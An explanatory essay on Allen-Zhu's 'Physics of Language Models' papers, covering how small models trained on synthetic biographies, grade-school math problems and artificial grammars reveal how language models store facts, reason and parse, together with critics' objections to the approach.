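# Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's "Physics of Language Models": studying language models through controlled synthetic experiments

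## What the series is and why it trains models from scratch

"Physics of Language Models" is a series of research papers on how language models learn to handle grammar, recall facts and reason. It began with Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Part 1, on how models learn the nested structure of a grammar, and had eight papers by November 2026. In most of them, the researchers generate artificial text with a program, train many small models on that text alone, change one property of the text or the model, and compare the results.

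A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which companies usually train further to follow instructions or to reason. Finished models, such as GPT or Llama, are models that somebody else has trained, usually on data that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers score and rank them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Synthetic data is training text generated by a program, so the experimenter knows and can adjust its content, difficulty and amount. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while predicting the next token.

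Zeyuan Allen-Zhu worked on theory before turning to language models. According to Yale FDS's *Zeyuan Allen-Zhu*, a speaker biography, Allen-Zhu earned a first degree in physics at Tsinghua and a doctorate at MIT, then worked on the mathematics of deep learning at Microsoft Research before joining FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The publication list in ML Anthology's *Allen-Zhu, Zeyuan* includes years of papers on optimization algorithms, several proofs about when very large neural networks can learn, and a co-authored 2022 paper on LoRA, now a standard way of adapting a trained model efficiently. Yuanzhi Li, who worked on many of those proofs, co-wrote Parts 1 to 3, and Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu joined for Part 2. Allen-Zhu wrote Part 4 alone.

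Part 1 studies language structure, and Part 2 studies reasoning, using synthetic grade-school math problems. Part 3 has three papers on knowledge, covering how a model stores and extracts facts, how it manipulates them, and how many it can hold for its size. Part 4 studies model architecture. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares architectures on five synthetic tasks and introduces Canon layers, small added components that mix each token's representation with those of the few tokens before it. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) then tests the same ideas in 64 training runs on natural web text. The Part 4.2 manuscript is dated December 9, 2025, and its results were public by then, but the manuscript only came out in November 2026, signed "Allen-Zhu Research". The experiments took place at FAIR.

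The clearest short statement of the programme is the abstract for *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu's 2024 tutorial at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It proposes dividing intelligence into "dimensions", such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, and building synthetic data for each. By adjusting the amount, type, difficulty and format of the data, Allen-Zhu hopes to find universal laws that hold for all language models, regardless of how the current version of GPT or Llama behaves.

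### How one study proceeds

The researchers pick a dimension, such as the storage of facts, and write a generator that produces text exercising that dimension and as little else as possible. They train models of several sizes on this text from random weights, varying one factor and holding the rest fixed. When they want to know how a model succeeds or fails, they probe its internal states. If they find a regularity, they state it as a law, then test it on other architectures, other data formats and larger models to see where it fails to hold.

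The slides for Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* describe how the researchers measure how much knowledge a model can store. A generator produces English sentences that express simple triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The researchers vary the number of invented people and, in a more abstract version of the data, the number of attributes, the size of the vocabulary, and the length and diversity of the values. They train models of different sizes and calculate how many bits of knowledge each has learned, using a theorem that gives a lower bound. They find a scaling law of about two bits per parameter, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. This calculation would be impossible for a model trained on the web, because nobody knows how many distinct facts the web contains.

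The word "physics" refers to this way of working. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu compares the synthetic tasks to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, idealized settings that physicists use to isolate one effect.

### The case against relying on finished models

Allen-Zhu argues that training dozens of models to study a simple skill is worth the expense, even though capable models are already available for anyone to question, because some things can't be learned from a finished model.

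One problem with studying an existing language model is that its training data may be unknown. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the report on a family of models that Meta released that year, describes two trillion tokens from a new mix of public sources but does not list the sources. Suppose such a model correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born. Without the training text, a researcher cannot tell whether the model extracted the answer from a biography or memorized it from a quiz that contained the same question. One remedy would be to delete such questions from the training text and train again. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, doubt that this would work even for someone who had the text. A filter that catches the exact question will miss a similar one (which city did Lincoln grow up in?), a French version, or an ungrammatical one.

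A benchmark score also combines several skills. The project's website gives the example of Llama 2's "world knowledge" scores, which are 63.6% for the model with 70 billion parameters and 48.9% for the one with 7 billion. Touvron and colleagues got these figures by averaging results on two collections of trivia questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, with five solved examples before each question. To answer correctly, a model must have stored the fact, retrieve it from the wording of the question, and infer the expected form of answer from the examples. The gap of almost fifteen points could come from any of these. Scores also depend on how the test is run. With one solved example instead of five, Touvron and colleagues report 33.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model on NaturalQuestions. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), which compares many models under one procedure, reports 27.0% for it, slightly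 below the 27.6% for the 13-billion-parameter version. If the test measured only knowledge, this result would imply that having five times as many parameters added none.

The remaining complaint is that a finished model is a single case. Establishing a law about the effect of size, or of some property of the data, requires many models that are alike in every other respect, and developers do not build their products that way. Even within the Llama 2 family, the largest model was trained with half the peak learning rate of the smallest (the learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters) and uses a different variant of attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Perhaps neither difference matters for trivia, but nobody can separate their effects from that of size afterwards.

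In remarks from 2024 on the website, Allen-Zhu compares work on finished models with observing monkeys. The examples are GPT-4 and Llama-3, both long since superseded. An observer can describe a monkey's behaviour at length and report that a second monkey does better, but did not raise either animal and cannot raise a hundred more with one thing changed in their upbringing. Han and Ji (2025) make similar distinctions in more neutral terms in a conference tutorial, *The Quest for A Science of Language Models*. They call the study of behaviour "ethology", the study of a model's components "physiology", and the search for laws across populations of models "physics", and treat all three as parts of one science.

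### The artificial biographies

Part 3.1 best illustrates what researchers gain by controlling how a model is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program draws the values at random and independently, except that the employer determines the city of work. It then writes a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing a template for each sentence from about fifty. In a typical biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

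The researchers first pretrain a small model (124 million parameters, the GPT-2 design with a modern way of encoding word positions) on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people, and test it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model has read those people's biographies but has never seen a question about them, so it cannot answer by repeating a question-and-answer pair it has memorized.

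With a single biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly. Given the start of a sentence, it predicted the first token of the missing attribute more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More capacity and repetition did not help. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the data, as did every fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried. Writing the same facts differently did improve the results.

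| What the model read about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The facts, architecture and training settings are the same in every row. Only the presentation of the facts differs, so it must be the cause of the difference in results.

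The breakdown by attribute suggests how it works. Most of the 9.7% comes from birth dates, where accuracy was 33%. In the unvaried text, the birth date always comes straight after the name, while the employer comes after a birth date, a city, a university and a field of study. A model can therefore predict the employer from those preceding details without linking it to the name, but a question supplies only the name. When the order is shuffled, the employer may come first, so the model can't always rely on the other details. Probes support this explanation, because they could recover all six attributes from the internal state at the name only in models that had read varied text.

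It would be hard to tell from a finished model why it can answer such questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's negative result seems to contradict GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answer them readily. The researchers attribute this to the internet, which repeats most facts in many wordings and orders, so those models were trained on varied text. They also found that when they mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one unvaried biography each. Varied wording and early exposure to questions can therefore each lead to correct answers, and web text contains plenty of both.

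Comparing famous people with obscure ones inside a single finished model will not separate the two either. Text mentions famous people more often and in more ways, and more quiz questions are about them. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that giving varied biographies to some of their invented people, the "celebrities", considerably raised accuracy for the others, whose text had not changed. The obscure people in a web-trained model are therefore not a clean control group, because training on text about the famous people has already changed how the model stores the obscure ones.

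The experiment's template biographies are far more uniform than anything people write, although the result also held for a companion set that Llama wrote in freer prose. The experiment also concerns knowledge, where the contrast between storing and extracting is sharp, so it does not show that every question about language models needs the same approach.

### What finished models can still show

The worry about remembered answers is weaker for some abilities than for others. Writing new questions after a model's training has ended, or keeping them private, works well when the question contains everything needed to answer it. In Part 4.2, for example, Allen-Zhu gives large base models a short passage containing people's birth years and asks for one of them. New or private questions work badly for testing stored knowledge, because a model can only recall a fact that its training text contained,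 and that text may well have contained the question too. This may be why the series makes its case against contamination most forcefully in a paper on knowledge.

For knowledge, the better reply is to make the training data public, as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo models do. Researchers can then check whether a question appeared in training, how often a fact appeared, and in how many forms. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of everyday knowledge in 30 models, including two from the OLMo family, chose one of its models because anyone can search that model's training data. Pythia also partly answers the single-case complaint, at least when the factor of interest is size, because its models come in a range of sizes and all read the same text in the same order.

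Researchers who can examine a model's open training corpus learn much more than those who only observe its behavior, and they have the advantage of working with natural text. But they can't change what the model was trained on. If the facts it can answer turn out to be those with many wordings, they will also be the frequent and famous ones, and researchers must separate these factors statistically. They could insert invented people into the open corpus, in one wording or five, and train again. That would be a sound experiment, perhaps a better one than the artificial biographies, but it would still require training a model.

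The complaint about mixed skills is correct, but it doesn't rule out learning from finished models. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), who defend the study of such models in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, agree with the complaint entirely. They write that performance data about a bicycle would not let anyone reconstruct its gears, and that benchmarks can only measure abilities someone has already thought of. Researchers learned by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarize an article if the letters "TL;DR" followed it, which no benchmark score would have shown. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer propose describing behaviour more carefully, in categories such as copying from the input, and using those descriptions to guide the search for mechanisms. For example, the observation that Transformers (the standard architecture) copy well led others to the attention components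 that do the copying.

Researchers who study animals have long faced the same difficulty. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles of evaluation drawn from research on animal cognition and applies them to transitive inference, the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C". People who study monkeys design tasks in which a shortcut and the real ability lead to different choices. A benchmark that mixes skills is a reason to design better tests, but those tests can be given to a finished model as easily as to one trained from scratch.

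A trained model is in some ways easier to study than any animal. Holtzman and colleagues note that a researcher can record the model's complete internal state, repeat an experiment exactly, and alter the parameters and then restore them. All of this requires access to the model's weights. A researcher who has only a company's interface can do much less, and the company may change the model between tests.

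The hardest objection for Allen-Zhu to answer is that the models people use are the ones that need explaining. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, responds to two common reasons for not studying those models. The first is that findings about a particular model go out of date within a year or so. The second is that a language model is a human tool rather than a natural kind, and so no more a subject for science than a toaster oven. Trott grants both some force, but replies that toaster ovens are understood by the people who designed them, whereas no one designed the behaviours of a large language model. And since people already rely on these systems, it is useful to know what went wrong when one fails. Trott also wants to know how many human mental abilities, such as reasoning about what other people know, a learner could acquire from language alone, a question that a model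 trained only on invented biographies cannot help answer.

Allen-Zhu has the stronger argument about obsolescence. Trott gives no real answer to the charge, and GPT-3, the subject of Trott's own experiments, is now mostly of historical interest. A law that held for all models would not become dated in this way. However, Holtzman and colleagues describe a case in which the search for such laws would fail. They imagine a "Newformer", a model with a wholly new design that is too expensive to train again and whose interesting behaviours do not appear in smaller versions. Researchers could not study those behaviours by training small models, so they could only observe the finished one. Whether real large models resemble the Newformer is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between abilities.

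So the argument for training from scratch holds, but over a narrower range than the monkey comparison implies. Careful work on a finished model with open weights can show what the model can do, where it fails and which internal components carry out a task. Training from scratch matters for finding out what in the training made the model that way, and the biography experiments are strong evidence for this. Two models can recite the same facts equally well while only one can use them, and the difference comes from training text that the user of a finished model cannot change.

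## Dividing intelligence into dimensions and building data for each

The artificial biographies test little besides how a model stores and retrieves facts. They belong to knowledge, one of the broad dimensions in the early papers. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu goes further and claims that researchers can break intelligence down into components that are "ideally atomic" and build a pretraining task for each. While a dimension only has to be convenient to study by itself, atomic skills would have to be the units that make up larger abilities, so that researchers who measured them all could say something about the whole.

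### Five tasks for five skills

Allen-Zhu chose the tasks by four criteria. One is that a task should not be shallow. Small models with few layers (the successive stages of computation in a model) can copy a passage, so copying does little to distinguish good architectures from bad ones. Another is that the model should solve the task without writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought). Allen-Zhu reasons that written steps multiply what a model can do internally. A model that takes four internal steps for each of eight written ones covers 32 steps, but only the four reflect its architecture.

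Tasks should not depend on length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training, because such results vary with the random seed and the order of the training data. Tasks should also test skills that matter in real use. Adding ten-digit numbers is not such a skill, since a model can use a calculator.

The ban on written steps is the most debatable of these, because the models people now use for hard problems do much of their reasoning in writing. The ban is meant to measure what a model can do between one written step and the next.

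| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a workable order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Store facts about invented people after 100 exposures to each biography |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate a nested arithmetic expression from memorized tables, giving only the answer |
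| Lano | Language structure | Write long sequences that obey an ambiguous artificial grammar |

Depo contains little besides the skill it tests. Each example lists links between items in random order, and every item points to exactly one item and has exactly one pointing to it. Suppose the links are C→A, B→E, A→D, E→C and D→B, and the model must find the item three steps after A. The chain is A→D→B→E, so the answer is E. The model must answer without writing any intermediate steps, because writing down D and B would reduce the problem to three simple lookups.

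The number of items and the maximum number of steps needed to answer a question determine the difficulty. One version has up to 375 items with short names and requires up to eight steps. The other has up to 125 items with names five to seven tokens long and requires up to 16 steps. Training includes problems of every number of steps up to the maximum, because a model trained on one-step and three-step problems but no two-step ones may learn the three-step problems only after a very long and unpredictable amount of training.

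All the models in a comparison train on the same examples in the same order for the same number of steps. Allen-Zhu therefore interprets a low score as slow learning, not as proof that the architecture could never learn the skill.

### A generator for grade-school math problems

iGSM, the problem generator that Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu introduced in Part 2.1, is older than the playground and much less bare. They modelled it on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one of these, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, and the question is how much more she needs. Researchers could not train a model from scratch on GSM8K, whose training set has only about 7,500 problems. They also suspected that the test questions had leaked onto the web.

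The generator starts from four hierarchies, each with four levels and about 100 items per level. The levels of one hierarchy are schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery. For each problem, it picks a few items from neighbouring levels and builds a structure graph that shows which of them can contain which. A link between "film studio" and "messenger backpack" creates a quantity, the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio.

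Next the program generates a dependency graph, which gives a rule for calculating each quantity from other quantities, a random number, or both. The exceptions are totals, such as the number of backpacks in a school, which follow from the structure graph. Finally the program writes one sentence for each rule, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

The easy example in Part 2.1 has six such sentences, among them "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17." The question is how many backpacks Central High has. Two of the sentences give quantities for another school, Riverview High, and are irrelevant to the answer. The solution works through the rest in an order that ensures each number is known before a later step uses it.

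| Quantity | Calculation | Value in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | given | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 |
| All backpacks in each film studio | 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The last column looks wrong because iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. For example, 30 becomes 7 and 154 becomes 16. In ordinary arithmetic, Central High would have 2,040 backpacks, and longer problems would produce far larger numbers. Language models make mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers often couldn't have told whether a wrong answer came from bad reasoning or bad multiplication. With only 23 possible values, even a small model can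 memorize the whole multiplication table.

They removed common sense for a similar reason. To solve a problem about a candle that burns for 12 hours at an inch an hour, a model must know that burning makes a candle shorter, and it could fail only because it lacks that fact. The problems still require some knowledge of the world. The example doesn't state that school daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, and a model has to learn this over many problems because each one mentions only a few items.

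### Accuracy and depth

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on two versions of the data, a medium one with problems that took at most 15 operations and a hard one with problems that took at most 21. They tested the models on problems with solution patterns kept out of training, and a program accepted a solution only if every step was right.

With the question placed after the problem, the main model solved 99.1% of medium problems with 15 operations and 99.4% of hard problems with 21. It also solved many problems that needed more operations than any in training. Its accuracy on medium problems was 91.8% at 20 operations and 76.8% at 23, and on hard problems it was 94.4% at 28 and 82.8% at 32. According to the ICLR 2025 version of the paper, these longer problems contain about as many tokens as the training problems, so they test longer reasoning more than longer text. The solutions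 almost never included an unnecessary step, and probes indicated that the model had identified the quantities it needed before it began to write.

The researchers also varied the shape of the model. In the introduction to Part 2.1, they report that a model with 16 layers and a width of 576 solves harder problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, although the 4-layer model is twice as large. (Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.) These figures don't quite match their list of models, in which the 16-layer model is 640 wide and the 576-wide model has 20 layers. Whichever model they meant, it did better than the 4-layer model. On hard problems with 32 operations, the 4-layer model solved 27.3%, the 16-layer model 88.5% and the 20-layer model 87.4%. When the question came before the problem, the gap was narrower, with the 4-layer model solving 53.2% and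 the 16-layer model 85.8%.

A conference slide by Allen-Zhu and colleagues overstates this result by presenting it as refuting OpenAI's scaling law, which they summarize as "only size matters". The scaling law describes the average error in predicting web text, of which mathematics is a tiny part. As the researchers point out in Part 2.1, depth could matter a great deal for mathematics without visibly changing that average.

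The result is better evidence for studying skills separately. In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li found that only total size matters for storing facts, even in models with two layers. Depth therefore seems crucial for one dimension and nearly irrelevant to another, and averaging the two into one score would hide this.

### Idealization and its critic

Physicists simplify problems because doing so has served them well. Allen-Zhu likens the synthetic tasks to Galileo's experiment at the tower of Pisa, where, as the story goes, bodies of different weights fell at the same rate. Outdoors a feather falls more slowly than a stone, and anyone who insisted on realistic conditions would have learned about air resistance before gravity. Similarly, the molecules of an ideal gas take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet the law for it predicts the pressure of ordinary air well.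 On this view, iGSM's absurd backpacks are acceptable if the absurdity removes things that would obscure the reasoning.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the problems in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). He calls them gibberish and thinks that better grammar would not fix a sentence about "each Parmesan Cheese's Grape". In arithmetic modulo 23, if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. Davis adds that the researchers could easily have avoided large numbers by choosing small, plausible values first and writing sentences to fit them.

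Davis also disputes that the data is highly diverse, because every sentence follows the same pattern. He does not consider a transformer trained only on these problems to be a language model. Davis accepts only one of the paper's main results, that the model learns to write the shortest solution.

Davis expects the reply that the point was to study an abstract setting, and asks why, in that case, the paper presents the equations as word problems. A title promising an analysis of "Systems of Arithmetic Constraints Computed Modulo 23" would not have drawn this criticism.

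iGSM problems vary in the structure of their solutions, but their language is monotonous. Allen-Zhu and colleagues estimate that the medium problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, ignoring words and numbers. Davis considers this small, calculating that it amounts to only about 3.9 choices per operation. The correct figure is about 4.5, the 15th root of 7 billion; 3.9 is the 15th root of 700 million. The correction makes little difference to the complaint, since Davis compares the patterns with meaningful 15-word English sentences and estimates that there are more than 10^50 of those. But the researchers needed only enough patterns to rule out memorization by a model with roughly 100 million parameters, and billions are enough for that.

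Davis could not find the size of the training set either. The settings in the paper's appendix imply about 39 billion tokens for the medium version and 52 billion for the hard one.

The argument over the term "language model" is about more than wording. Davis holds that training data shapes a model's behaviour at least as much as architecture does, and the biography experiment supports this. If so, a model trained only on iGSM may solve problems quite differently from one trained on the web.

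Allen-Zhu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Davis directly. ICLR's reviewers considered the full paper, but the published version is an extended abstract, and it does not cite Davis's review. In a footnote, Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that they chose modulus 23 to separate reasoning from arithmetic, and state that their conclusions would hold with 2003. If so, the tiny multiplication table does not account for the results. But the larger modulus would not make the problems more realistic, since Central High, for example, would have 37 backpacks. Davis's suggestion of small, plausible values would also have kept the arithmetic easy.

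The researchers also decline to claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, a caution already present in the version Davis reviewed. They are less careful when they take similar mistakes by GPT-4 and GPT-4o on iGSM problems, such as calculating quantities the question did not require, as confirmation that their findings "connect to practice".

Davis is right that iGSM shows little about how models handle the language and common sense of real word problems, which is the part that interests many researchers. But the charge that the data is nothing more than equations goes too far, because models have to learn the categories, which no single problem states. The comparison with physics also has a weakness that Davis does not mention. Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails and can correct it for the size and attraction of real molecules, but nobody has a comparable correction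 for predicting GSM8K performance from an iGSM score.

### Do the skills add up?

The division into skills could be poor even if each task measures its skill well. Allen-Zhu describes the skills in the five tasks as "non-overlapping", and there is good evidence that some of them are at least distinct. Linear models, which replace full attention with a fixed-size running memory, store more facts per parameter than Transformers in Capo but follow shorter chains in Depo. If the two tasks measured a single ability, the same models should do better at both.

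Other tasks clearly require some of the same skills. Depo and Brevo both require a model to look up links stated in the text. Allen-Zhu's breakdown of the Brevo results shows that, on the largest graphs, a 12-layer Transformer answered 65% of questions correctly when the dependencies went one level deep and 42% when they went five levels deep. Some of the decline may come from longer answers, but it suggests that Brevo, the test of breadth, also partly tests depth. Mano combines recalling entries from a table with working through a nested calculation, so it does not isolate a single skill.

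It matters more whether skills measured separately predict performance on tasks that combine them, and the series' own results suggest that they often don't. Allen-Zhu recounts in Part 4.2 that in earlier experiments, models that could retrieve stored facts flexibly still struggled to classify or compare them unless they wrote the facts down first. Models trained on iGSM, by contrast, do complicated internal reasoning about quantities given in the problem. The comparison is loose because the models and their training differed, but it gives no reason to think that a model that stores facts well and reasons well can also reason about stored facts. Allen-Zhu treats reasoning about stored facts as a separate skill and built Mano to measure it. This was sensible, but if any combination of skills may need its own task, five skills could require ten tasks for the pairs alone, and the list has no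 obvious end.

A model that performs a step almost perfectly can still fail when it has to perform that step twice. In the birth-year test from Part 4.2, all 24 kinds of base model gave the right year at least 99% of the time when the passage contained no other text. In the two-step version, the passage gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then say when one of those others was born. If the two steps were independent lookups, accuracy should have been about 98%. All the models except the largest Transformers scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing, and those Transformers reached only about 50%.

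Allen-Zhu attributes this mainly to the training data, in which such reasoning is too rare. Results on Depo support that explanation, because much smaller Transformers with Canon layers learn chains of eight or even 16 steps when their training text includes many examples. Linking one lookup to the next therefore seems to be a separate skill that models must learn. This is a reason to give reasoning depth its own dimension and to avoid predicting a complex ability from the score on a simple one.

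At present, Allen-Zhu decides which skills count as atomic, and he describes the five tasks as "only a starting point". The four criteria help in choosing tasks that distinguish architectures, but none of them tests whether a skill has smaller parts. *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, instead takes its list of skills from the Common Core, an American school curriculum. It generates problems for 44 fine-grained skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, and uses them to follow how open-weight models develop during training. A curriculum is less arbitrary than one researcher's choice, but it was written for children, and a model's abilities may not divide into the same skills.

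Researchers could train models on two of the synthetic tasks together and test whether the scores on each task predict performance on problems that need both skills. This experiment could settle more questions about dividing intelligence into dimensions than a better list of dimensions would. It would also need little computing, since Allen-Zhu estimates that a single run in the playground takes 10 to 128 hours on one high-end chip.

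## Reading a model's internal states when the right answer is known

Two models can reach the same score on a synthetic task in different ways, so Allen-Zhu and his co-authors use probes to find out what a model computes on the way to its answer. Synthetic data helps here too, because the program that generates each example can also supply every intermediate quantity in it.

### How a probe works

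Researchers first freeze the trained model's parameters. They run the model on many texts and record its internal state, a list of 768 numbers in the main models of Parts 1 and 2.1, at a chosen layer and token. For each text, they also record the correct value of some property, such as whether a certain quantity is needed to answer the question. They then train a small classifier to predict the property from the internal state, and test it on new texts. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It can do little computation itself, so if it predicts the property accurately, the model must have already done most of the computation.

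A probe can also be accurate just because one answer is far more common than the others or because the property is obvious from the surface of the text. Researchers therefore compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They also train the same probe on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

With natural text, people have to supply the correct values. Linguists annotate sentence structure according to some theory of grammar, but much of what a model might represent has no annotations. In Part 1, Allen-Zhu and Li add that explaining how a model performs a task requires a well-defined algorithm to compare it with. They argue that for almost all of the impressive skills of language models, no algorithm exists other than the model itself. They therefore picked a hard task that has a textbook solution.

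### Parsing an artificial grammar

The task is to write strings that obey a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only words are left. In a toy grammar, a sentence might be phrase A followed by phrase B, or B followed by A. Phrase A is either "x y" or "x x", and phrase B is either "x y x" or "y y". After "x y x", it is unclear whether the first two letters are a complete A or the start of a B. If the next letter is y, the sentence must be A followed by B, "x y x y x". If it is x, the sentence started with B.

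The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems, stores the results and combines them. For "x y x y x", a parser would record that letters 1–2 and letters 3–4 could each be an A, and that letters 1–3 and letters 3–5 could each be a B. It would then look for two adjacent phrases that together cover the whole string, and find only the A in letters 1–2 and the B in letters 3–5.

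The hardest of the main grammars in Part 1 has seven levels, compared with the toy grammar's three. Its strings use only the digits 1, 2 and 3, and half of them are between 191 and 302 tokens long. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer models on 4.9 billion tokens from each grammar, without marking where phrases began or ended. They then used a probe to identify the phrase containing each token at every level. The probe could combine internal states from the whole string, but its weights depended only on position, so it remained linear.

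| Model, on the hardest grammar | Smallest phrases | Middle level | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 100% | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2 with fixed, uniform attention | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in missing tokens | 100% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Random weights | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

The probe's 93.5% on the largest phrases is less impressive given that it gets 68.6% from the random model, but the gap is still wide. DeBERTa is a useful second control because it can often fill in a missing token from its neighbours without working out the structure of the whole string. The probe recovers much less about the largest phrases from DeBERTa, so it wouldn't get such high scores from just any trained model.

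The models also store the information where a parser would need it. A probe that could read only a phrase's last token and that token's immediate neighbours still identified the phrase accurately.

The other half of the evidence comes from attention. To join two neighbouring phrases, a dynamic-programming parser must look back from the end of the second to what it stored at the end of the first. Attention in these models depends heavily on distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one phrase to the nearest end of another. They take this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, though they can't say which of its exponentially many versions the models mimic.

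I would be wary of "largely mimic".

The probes tested only for phrases that belong to the correct parse. A dynamic-programming parser also stores candidates that don't end up in that parse, like the B in letters 1–3 of the toy string. Any other procedure that found the correct parse would have produced the same probe results. Allen-Zhu and Li answer that the entries on the correct parse are the only ones that every version of a dynamic-programming parser has to compute.

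A bigger difficulty is that the model with uniform attention encodes the parse in its internal states as well as any other model in the table. Each of its attention heads averages a fixed number of preceding tokens, whatever they are, so it cannot single out the ends of phrases. Its predictions were somewhat worse than the best model's. On the hardest grammar, they diverged from the true probabilities by 0.0011, compared with 0.0004 for the model with relative positions and 0.0046 for the original GPT-2 design. A model can therefore encode the parse without singling out phrase ends, though attention to them may well improve its predictions.

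### Six questions about a math problem

The iGSM problems about schools and backpacks need a different probe, because each question concerns a named quantity and there are around 100,000 possible names. In Part 2.1, Allen-Zhu and colleagues cut the text off at the point they want to study and add the quantity's name between two special markers. They then train a linear classifier on the last layer's state at the closing marker. Because the model wasn't trained on text in this form, they also train a small adjustment to how it encodes its input, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The adjustment has rank 8, meaning it can shift the 768 numbers that encode each token along only eight directions.

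| Task | What the probe has to determine | Where it reads |
|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | Is A necessary for the answer? | After the problem and question |
| dep(A, B) | Does A depend on B, directly or through other quantities? | After the problem |
| known(A) | Has the solution already calculated A? | Between solution sentences |
| value(A) | What is A's value, if the solution has calculated it? | Between solution sentences |
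| can_next(A) | Could the next sentence calculate A? | Between solution sentences |
| nece_next(A) | Is A both necessary and ready to calculate? | Between solution sentences |

On medium problems, the probe correctly predicted whether a quantity was necessary 99.8% of the time with 15 operations, the most in training, and 94.7% of the time with 23. A single accuracy figure would be misleading for two of the tasks, dependency and nece_next, because always answering "no" would be right 83% and 92% of the time. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for each answer. With 23 operations, the dependency probe was right on 99.5% of true dependencies and 99.2% of false ones, and the nece_next probe was right on 93.4% of positive cases and 99.1% of negative ones. Except on the hardest problems, all six probes were also clearly more accurate than the same probes on a model with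 random weights.

Probing each layer of a 20-layer model showed that early layers identified the necessary quantities closest to the question, and later layers identified those several steps further away. This fits the finding that deeper models solve longer problems, and suggests that the model traces dependencies back from the question layer by layer.

The researchers conclude that the model has the full list of necessary quantities before it writes anything. Davis thinks this adds nothing to the finding that the model writes the shortest solution, because the model couldn't do that reliably without computing the entire solution first. But the model could also write the shortest solution by searching, before each sentence, for one quantity that is both necessary and ready to compute. Having the complete list at the outset would therefore be a separate and significant finding.

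The probe doesn't establish when the model works out the answer. Adding a quantity's name amounts to asking about it, and the frozen model then processes that name through all its layers with access to the whole problem, so it could work out the answer at that point. The comparison with random weights shows that the ability comes from pretraining, but not that the list existed before the name appeared.

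### Dependencies nobody asked about

The dependency probe worked even for quantities irrelevant to the question, detecting 99.5% of their true dependencies in problems with 15 operations. The training solutions never calculate such quantities, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be the first evidence of a language model learning skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data. They add that it may be an early sign of where the "general" in artificial general intelligence could come from.

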